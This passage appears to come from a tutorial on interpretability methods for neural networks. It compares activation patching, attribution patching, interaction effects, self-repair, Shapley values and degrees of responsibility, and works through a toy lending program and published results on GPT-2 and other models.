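The slope is 1 for half the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the amount the decision changed. This average slope is the influence as Leino and colleagues define it, with the points on the path as the distribution of interest.

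The method was designed for inputs, but we can also apply it to an internal activation. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps between zero and a feature's actual value. If only one activation moves and the steps are small enough, the result is exactly the effect of patching it. But this takes several runs per component, whereas patching takes one. Moving many activations together reduces the number of runs but changes what the score measures. If both checks move from 0 to 1 together under rule A, each gets a score of 1/2, although the noising effect of each is 0.

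Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, move the model's input along the path and let the neurons respond. They define the *conductance* of a neuron y as

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where F is the model's output and the $x_i$ are its inputs, such as pixels. At each point on the path, we multiply the output's slope with respect to the neuron by how much the neuron itself moves, then add up the results. A neuron scores 0 if it never changes along the path, or if the output never responds to it.

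### Should the scores add up?

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer sum to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. This property is called *completeness*. Internal influence doesn't have it. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' simplest example, a neuron computes y = −x and the network outputs y. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1, which they call "highly undesirable".

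Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The slope for y is positive because raising y would raise the output, but y fell in this case, so its contribution to the change was negative.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared several scores with ablation. They used 100 inputs for each of two models, one that recognises objects in photographs and one that judges whether a review is positive. They switched off groups of neurons called filters, one filter at a time, and measured how much the model's output fell. The table gives the average correlation between each score and these drops in output.

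| Score | Photographs | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The comparison favours scores that account for how much the neuron's activation changes. Switching off a neuron lowers its activation to zero, so the simplest estimate of the effect is its slope times its activation. That score did best on both models and is the better one for predicting the effect of ablating one filter, though Dhamdhere and colleagues describe its advantage as an artefact of ablating filters one at a time. Internal influence did badly partly because it is only the slope, so it does not estimate this effect.

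Two other tests give stronger evidence for conductance. In the first, switching off the filters with the highest conductance changed the photograph model's answer after 3.7 filters on average, whereas switching off the ten with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of 100 images. In the second, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a few filters to tell five categories apart. With five filters, accuracy was 69% when the filters were chosen by conductance, 57% by gradient × activation and 49% by internal influence. With twenty, it was 88%, 84% and 73% respectively. However, this second test measures how well the filters predict a category, which may differ from how much the original model depends on them.

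The argument for completeness is that it puts scores in the same units as the output and makes them add up to the whole change in the output. Leino and colleagues reply that this is reasonable to require of attribution, which divides up an output, but not of influence, which measures how sensitive the output is to changes. They point out that even for attribution, game theorists have two established measures of voting power, and only one is complete. Which measure is appropriate depends on how independent the inputs are. They add that integrated gradients may rely on unrealistic inputs, such as the very dark photographs on a path from a black image to a photograph.

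The lending program supports their reply. If we compare the applicant who passed both checks with the one who failed both, conductance gives each check 1/2 under both rule A and rule B, so it can't tell the rules apart, although noising can. If the lender instead approves only people who pass exactly one check, it refuses both applicants. The output doesn't change, so complete scores must sum to 0, and here each check gets 0. Yet overwriting either check would get the first applicant the loan. Completeness is therefore useful for dividing up the change in output between two cases, but it can hide what would happen if we intervened on one component.

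### Estimating every patch at once

*Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching. In the notation we used for noising, the estimate for a component M is

$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \;\approx\; \big(M(a) - M(a')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\bigg|_{a}$$

A gradient-based score can estimate the effect of replacing a clean activation with a corrupted one by multiplying the difference between them by the gradient in the clean run. If the activation is a vector, we multiply entry by entry and add up the results. Gradient × activation is the same estimate with zero as the replacement value.

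For each pair of prompts, the method needs two ordinary runs to store the activations and one backward pass to get the slopes, however many components there are. It can also score the connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and MLPs (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

The estimate is exact if the quantity of interest changes linearly with the activation. Otherwise it can be too low or too high. In the counting version of rule A, moving x from 2 to 0 has an estimated effect of 0 and a real effect of 1. Moving x from 0.9 to 2 has an estimated effect of 1.1 and a real effect of 0.1.

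*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with exact patching for every connection in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were about twice as large on average. When the researchers gradually moved the worst-estimated connections towards their corrupted values, the effect levelled off partway, as in the second example above. Even so, keeping the highest-scoring connections recovered known circuits well, perhaps because this only requires important connections to score higher than unimportant ones.

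The method fails completely with some quantities of interest. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a patched model's predictions have moved from the original model's. In the clean run this divergence is 0, its lowest possible value, so its slope is also 0 and every component gets a score of 0.

### Repairing the estimates

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter. We rank all the components by their estimates, then patch the highest-ranked ones to measure their effects exactly. This catches estimates that are too high, and each one takes only one extra run, but we may never test a component whose estimate is too low. Their fixes to the method therefore focus on important components that the estimates miss.

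Saturated attention is a common reason that gradient-based scores underestimate influence. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position it can read, and converts the matches into weights that sum to 1. If nearly all the weight is on one token, a small change to the query has almost no effect, although replacing the query could move the head's attention to another token. Kramár and colleagues recompute these weights exactly with the replaced query or key, and use gradients only for the steps that follow. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra runs.

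The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the answer's score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its real effect is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is −10 instead of −9, the neuron appears to have no effect. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute an estimate each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This takes a backward pass for each layer.

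They tested both repairs on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. On one pair of prompts about cities and countries, the attention repair produced most of the improvement for attention components, and blocking layers improved the scores of a few neurons that the original method had badly underrated. For two of the three neurons that improved most, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of blocking layers, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

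Kramár and colleagues check for components that the estimates still miss by patching random groups of components and comparing the results with and without each one. This gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any undetected effect, if the effects of patching several components roughly add up. They test how well the estimates rank components, not whether the estimated sizes are right.

Hanna and colleagues combine attribution patching with integrated gradients. They run the model on several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, with five being enough in practice, and average the gradients. This helps when gradients are near zero and makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable as a metric. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from ordinary attribution patching, although circuits based on exact patching were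 sometimes better.

### How close the estimates come

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest real effects, averaged the errors in their estimates, and divided by the range of real effects across all components. They also tested a correction for *curvature*, the rate at which the slope itself changes. It adds

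$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

to the estimate, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A version with several steps divides the change into equal parts and recalculates the slope and curvature for each. The table gives the error for six of the 14 combinations.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
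|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, choosing a later year | 7.4% | 0.6% | not measured |
| GPT-2, completing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, completing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The errors were largest for facts, where the correction barely helped. These prompts were corrupted by inserting a random token, which may partly explain this. On Pythia-410M, integrated gradients with ten steps still had an error of 64%. This is surprising because Zhang and Wang moved one head at a time, so the method should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases.

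The overall rankings were more accurate than the estimated effect sizes, but their rank correlations were only between 0.35 and 0.72. One GPT-2 head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The one-step correction raised its rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the component. Correcting for a neuron's own activation function is easy, but doing so raised the error to more than 750%. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

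It is unclear when the curvature correction is worth using. It takes at least two backward passes for each component, while exact patching takes one ordinary run. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) therefore use the extra computation for exact patching. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign, so the researchers patch a small representative sample and add its median error to the estimates for the unpatched components. They use the remaining computation to patch the components with the largest estimates.

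With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative, since the results got worse in eight of nine settings when the median error came from the components with the largest estimates.

Errors can also recur across prompts. For factual recall, Zhang and colleagues learned each component's typical error from one set of prompts and used that error to correct the component's estimated average effect on other prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On a name-completion task, however, the same approach increased the error by 52% in one of those models, so a correction learned on some prompts needs to be checked on others.

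A different research group, Wulff and Cangelosi, also found a mismatch in the robot model π0.5, where the correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.089. For instructions with the wrong direction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any corruption, but the measured effect was negative. They patched whole layers, and Kramár and colleagues had warned that the approximation might be poor in this case because a larger change leaves more room for the slope to vary. A model has far fewer layers than neurons, so patching each layer exactly is often practical.

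## Why can a component that matters score close to zero?

Even an exact patch, which avoids the errors of a gradient estimate, can give a score near zero to a component that the model relies on. Under rule A, for example, noising either check alone doesn't change the decision for the applicant who passed both, but they would be refused the loan if both checks were set to 0.

### Interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace this problem to a quantity inside the noising effect, the *interaction*. It combines the outputs of the clean run, the corrupted run and the two patched runs:

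$$\text{interaction} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

To see where this comes from, we can subtract the denoising effect from the noising effect:

$$\big[Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))\big] - \big[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')\big]$$

These are the same four terms, so the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Noising measures M's effect while the rest of the model runs on the clean input, and denoising measures it while the rest runs on the corrupted input. The interaction is therefore how much the state of the rest of the model changes M's effect.

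The table works this out for `m1` under four lending rules. The last lender offers $10,000 for each check that an applicant passes.

| Rule | Both checks clean | Only `m1` clean | Only `m1` corrupted | Both corrupted | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (either check) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B (both checks) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Exactly one check | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
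| $10,000 per check | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |

Under rule A, passing the collateral check makes the income check unnecessary, so the interaction is negative. Under rule B, the income check has an effect only if the applicant also passes the collateral check, so the interaction is positive. Under the third rule, passing the income check gets an applicant the loan if their collateral is poor but loses it if their collateral is good.

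The last lender has no interaction because passing the income check adds $10,000 whatever the result of the other check. More generally, the interaction is zero whenever the output is a sum of two parts, one that depends on M and another that depends on everything else. For a smooth function, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that goes around the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later computation. We can check this with the formulas for the lending rules. Rule A is m1 + m2 − m1·m2, and the coefficient of the product is −1, the same as the interaction. The coefficient is +1 for rule B and −2 for the third rule.

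### Why transformers nearly always have it

The residual stream makes it very difficult to avoid interaction by finding a component that all the relevant information has to pass through. When we noise one head, the stream still carries the clean outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer past the noised head.

Later layers then receive a sum of clean and corrupted values, and the effect of each term depends on the others. This is because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, an MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly, and the model rescales the whole vector before each attention and MLP step.

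The size of the interaction depends partly on how much the two prompts differ. This explains why the noising and denoising rankings agreed on the grammar task, where only one word changed, but not on name completion with unrelated names. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose from 0.509 to 0.919. As the researchers moved a head's activation towards its corrupted value, the head's interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

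Choosing more similar prompts is only a partial solution, because it can hide components. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so it doesn't test the heads that detect repetition. Noising with these prompts would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when the names are unrelated.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interaction in 129 small transformers that a compiler called Tracr built from human-written programs. Researchers use such models to test circuit-finding methods because they know in advance what each part does. In 99 of the 129, no component had any measurable interaction. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually just add up. A method could therefore pass these tests and still fail on a trained model.

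### Which heads each ranking misses

Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads in the name-completion circuit do, so we can see which kinds of head the interaction affects. The table gives averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
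|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 | 8 | 3 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The name movers resemble the checks under rule A because restoring one improves the answer far more than corrupting one worsens it. Corrupting L9H6 even improves the answer slightly.

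The heads that detect the repeated name resemble the checks under rule B. Corrupting one of them in a clean run does a lot of damage, but restoring one in a corrupted run has almost no effect because the rest of the model is processing a sentence with no repeated name. The S-inhibition head L8H6, for example, ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising.

So we can't fix the problem by switching from noising to denoising. Noising puts all nine of the circuit's heads that detect repetition or prepare for it in its top 26, while denoising puts only one of them, L5H5, in its top 26. But the four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising and only between 15 and 128 under noising.

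A head's denoising effect also varies widely across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation is larger than the average effect, so the average is a poor estimate of the effect on any one prompt.

### Interaction within groups

If we ablate two components A and B together, the joint effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects. The difference is their *cross-interaction*:

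$$\text{effect of A and B together} = \text{effect of A} + \text{effect of B} + \text{cross-interaction}$$

The cross-interaction is positive for two components that can replace each other and negative for two that are useless without each other. Its sign is easy to misread because the interaction of `m1` has the opposite sign under both rules. Under rule A, noising either check alone has no effect and noising both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, and the interaction of `m1` is −1. Under rule B, noising either check alone has an effect of 1, and so does noising both, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the interaction of `m1` is +1.

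Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both kinds of interaction in GPT-2 small. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a head that supplies its signal had negative cross-interactions. They found a positive interaction between two MLPs in a task where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score for later years by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates how much the model depends on them.

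A group of three or more components has a cross-interaction for every pair, every trio, and so on, so ablating more components can do less damage. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts.

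This happens because the 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated. Ablating these heads lowers the result by 1.44 in the first case and improves it by about 1.1 in the second. The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness ablates everything outside the circuit but leaves the circuit intact, so a small drop in that test doesn't show that the other heads do little in all circumstances.

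### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers saw this problem in practice before they had a formula for it. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small only by removing the three name movers as a group. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the model compensates. Removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects.

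Wang and colleagues labeled eight heads "backups" because their direct effect on the answer exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed, so a head could qualify without gaining any influence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared each head's effect before and after the removal and found that it hardly changed for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. The effect of another backup, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

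McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole layers of their 7-billion-parameter model and named it the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's chosen token, and compared this with how much the score fell when they ablated the layer. The score should fall by at least the direct effect, because ablation also harms later layers that depend on the missing output. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the direct effect.

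After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was gone. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define *self-repair* as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many later heads across several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better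 without the head.

### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 developed backup components because of *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that networks with backups perform better. But McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components and have a similar effect.

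Rushing and Nanda found that part of self-repair comes from a scaling step. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the last vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually makes the vector smaller, so the remaining components' contributions are larger after the division. They estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. Different prompts involve different neurons, and they doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

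Another hypothesis is that each layer slightly improves the model's current guess. If so, a later layer has more to correct when an earlier one has done less, and self-repair needs no dedicated mechanism.

Later work gives some support to the idea that compensation is part of normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied runs with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, and the strength of this correction depended on how much that layer had written. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It can't explain every case of self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show it.

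Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half the effect of the statement's truth on the answer. They then gradually changed the signal in these neurons and measured how later components responded.

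Of the 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change in the main signal, whereas spares that switch on after a failure should do nothing until the signal falls past some point. Of these 68, 52 were *counterweights*, which push against the main signal and push less as it weakens. One neuron in a Gemma model reduced the model's lead for the correct answer by 2.1 in a normal run. When the researchers pushed the main signal far enough the other way, this neuron supported the correct answer by 3.9. On this account, ablation removes the signal that the counterweight was opposing, and an observer mistakes the weaker opposition for a repair.

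The evidence for proportional responses is good within the range of normal activations. Lines fitted to three strengths of signal predicted the response at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one main task. They also selected components that write words about truth and falsehood, so 52 out of 68 isn't an estimate of how common counterweights are. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling the final vector, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, although the two studies ablated different things. In the name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

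A counterweight makes a score small for a different reason than rule A does. Suppose a head adds 10 to the right answer's score and a later neuron always subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds. Corrupting the head lowers the answer's score by 3, and restoring it raises the score by 3. The interaction is zero, and the head's low score is correct because its net effect on the answer is only 3. Comparing the head's direct effect with its total effect would reveal the other 7. With rule A, the low noising score is also correct for one check, but it poorly predicts what happens if both checks fail.

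### Ways to find what single scores miss

Each way of finding hidden components requires more runs. The table gives the number of runs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads.

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Noise each head | 146 |
| Noise and denoise each head | 290 |
| Ablate each head with and without three chosen heads | 284 |
| Ablate every pair of heads | 10,296 |
| Ablate every combination of heads | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

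Measuring both effects roughly doubles the work and gives the interaction with no further runs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) supports this approach by proving that noising recovers every input to an AND gate but not to an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods recover the inputs when the inputs' effects simply add. But these measurements treat the rest of the model as one block, so they don't show which other heads a given head depends on.

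Noising and denoising can also miss a backup completely. The head L11H2 has a noising effect of −0.359 and a denoising effect of −0.361, so its interaction is almost zero and it appears to harm the model in all conditions. Removing the name movers changes its effect from −0.36 to +0.24, which means it then helps the model.

Gong and colleagues address this by ablating every head twice, once in the normal model and once after removing a chosen group, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. In the lending program under rule A, noising either `m2` or the log entry `m3` has an effect of 0. If we first set `m1` to 0, the effect of `m2` rises to 1, while the effect of `m3` stays at 0. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on one component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the normal model can always distinguish components like `m2` from components like `m3`.

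When the three name movers were removed, a randomly picked backup head ranked above a randomly picked other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the normal model alone. Removing other trios of heads, chosen because their removal did similar damage, gave a figure of about 40%, worse than chance, so the method was detecting something specific to the name movers. But someone has to know which group to remove, and for name completion that knowledge came from Wang and colleagues' manual work.

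Testing every combination of components would remove the need to guess, but that is impossible even in GPT-2 small. Testing every pair is feasible in that model, though it misses backups that appear only when three heads fail together, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues think researchers should report interaction as a finding instead of trying to remove it. They compare it to a study of a stomach infection in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older people. An average over all ages would have hidden this difference. In a model, a large interaction means that a component's effect may change with the prompt, and that a ranking based on one head at a time may leave something out. The sign of the interaction also gives a clue to the component's role, which could help researchers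 decide which groups to ablate together.

This is a sensible use of a number that takes only one extra run per component, but the clue is sometimes ambiguous. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, even though induction heads help the model find the right name and negative name movers hinder it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell the two apart because Wang and colleagues had already described the circuit. They caution that other behaviours may not divide into such distinct groups of heads.

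## Can a decision be divided into shares of responsibility?

Scores for single components often don't add up to the decision. For the applicant who passed both checks, noising gives each check a score of 0 under rule A, although the two checks together determine the whole decision. Under rule B, each check scores 1, so the scores total 2 for one approval. To assign credit for a joint result, some researchers borrow a rule from game theory for dividing money, and others borrow definitions of cause and responsibility from philosophy and law.

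### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To use his method on a program, we start from the corrupted run, restore the components to their clean values one at a time, and credit each component with the change that follows. The credit depends on the order, so we average it over every possible order. The *Shapley value* of component $i$ is

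$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,v(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\,\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of components, $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders, $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the quantity of interest when only the components in $S$ have their clean values.

| Order | Rule A: credit to `m1` | Rule A: credit to `m2` | Rule B: credit to `m1` | Rule B: credit to `m2` |
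|---|---|---|---|---|
| `m1` first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `m2` first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The log entry `m3` gets 0 under both rules, because restoring it never changes the decision.

When only two components matter, a component's Shapley value is the average of its denoising effect (when it is added first) and its noising effect (when it is added last). The average doesn't show which effect was large, so it can't be used to distinguish rule A from rule B.

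The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other division meets all of these requirements:

- The shares add up to the whole change in the quantity of interest (completeness again).
- A component that never makes a difference, whatever else is present, gets 0.
- Two components that are interchangeable in every setting get equal shares.
- If we add two quantities of interest together, each component's shares add too.

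The method gives responsibility to backup steps, which noising misses. If passing any one of ten interchangeable checks is enough to get a loan, each check gets 1/10 of the responsibility when an applicant passes all ten.

### Shapley values for neurons

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the method to image classifiers. Their larger network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters (groups of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image), and the number of ways to combine them has more than 5,000 digits. They therefore estimated the values by sampling. They removed filters from the full network one at a time in a random order, fixing each at its average output, and recorded each drop in accuracy. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they counted the remaining drops as 0. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100. In a smaller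 network, this last step cut the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change the accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with conductance, the gradient-based score that divides up a change in output.

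| Test | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to remove before accuracy falls to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 filters specific to them | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy at judging gender in a balanced set of faces, after removing harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters to remove to stop an attack with altered images | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after stopping the attack (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

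The face result is the most useful. The network classified the gender of Black women correctly only 54.7% of the time, and removing the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9% without retraining. The attack result is weaker because an attacker who knows which filters were removed can design a new attack.

All five tests favour the Shapley value somewhat, because it is calculated by removing filters and the tests remove filters too. The most valuable filters also tended to be in early layers. Much of the network depends on those layers, so a filter's large share may show only that later filters can't work without it. When Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters specific to one category, they first excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy.

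Later work extends the method to language models. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) removes combinations of units in models as large as the 56-billion-parameter Mixtral-8×7B and reports finding parts that specialise in particular languages. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) avoids sampling by dividing the importance of a single attention head among its queries, keys and values. Each of the three can be either clean or corrupted, which gives only eight combinations, so exact shares are easy to compute.

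### Objections to the shares

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticises the use of Shapley values for a model's inputs. One objection is that the shares depend on what we count as a separate input. Some versions of the method take correlations between values into account. Under rule A, an average applicant has a 3/4 chance of approval and the applicant who passed both checks is certain to be approved, so these versions divide a difference of 1/4. They give the two checks 1/8 each. If we also list the log entry, all three values get 1/12 each. The collateral check's share has fallen by a third, although the program is the same.

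Breaking the correlations solves this problem, because the log entry then gets 0. But the shares still change if we split a component that the program does use. Suppose the income check has two lines, one for salary and one for length of employment, and an applicant passes the check only by satisfying both. If we treat the check as one component, it gets 1/2 under rule A. If we treat it as two, each line gets 1/6 and the collateral check gets 2/3. Similarly, a layer's total share could depend on whether a researcher divides credit among attention heads or among whole layers.

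Breaking the correlations between inputs also lets developers hide a model's bias. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the unrealistic combinations of inputs that a popular Shapley method tests. The method then assigns shares of responsibility that make the models look fair.

Kumar and colleagues also discuss a fix proposed by Frye and others, which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The log entry then gets 0 even if we respect correlations. But `m1` comes first in two of the three permitted orders, so if all three count equally, it gets 1/6, while the collateral check still gets only 1/12. Kumar and colleagues object instead that the results are sensitive to how much we know about what causes what. This matters less inside a program, where we know which values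 each line reads.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a more basic objection, proving that an input irrelevant to a decision can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. An input is irrelevant in this sense if it appears in no irreducible rule that explains the decision. Shapley values therefore seem better suited to choosing which filters to remove than to explaining the decision on one applicant's loan.

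### Did this event cause this outcome?

To explain a single decision, we need to know whether a particular event caused a particular outcome. This is called *actual causation*, as distinct from general causation, as in "smoking causes cancer". A full record of the system isn't enough to establish it, as *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. Its developers can record every parameter and state, but it is still hard to say which stones on the board led to a particular move.

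The but-for test works badly when there are several causes. If Mr. B wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so no vote counts as a cause under the test. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows us to change other facts first. If five of the other voters had chosen Mr. G, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for Mr. B would have been decisive. Such a change is called a *contingency*. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency that doesn't change the outcome by itself.

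Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election $k$ is 5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election every winning vote is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1.

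For the applicant who passed both checks, approval under rule A depends on `m1` only after we make one change, setting `m2` to 0, so each check has a degree of 1/2. Under rule B, approval already depends on each check, so each has a degree of 1. The log entry has a degree of 0 under both rules. The table compares these degrees with Shapley values, using an election in which all of Mr. B's supporters vote for Mr. G as the baseline.

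| Case | Degree of responsibility of each | Total | Shapley value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, two checks passed | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rule B, two checks passed | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6–5 election, six winning votes | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 11–0 election, eleven winning votes | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 | 1 |

So degrees of responsibility distinguish the two rules, but they aren't shares, because six people can each be fully responsible for the same result. The degrees also depend on which outcome we are explaining. For the applicant who failed both checks, each failure has a degree of 1 for the denial under rule A and 1/2 under rule B.

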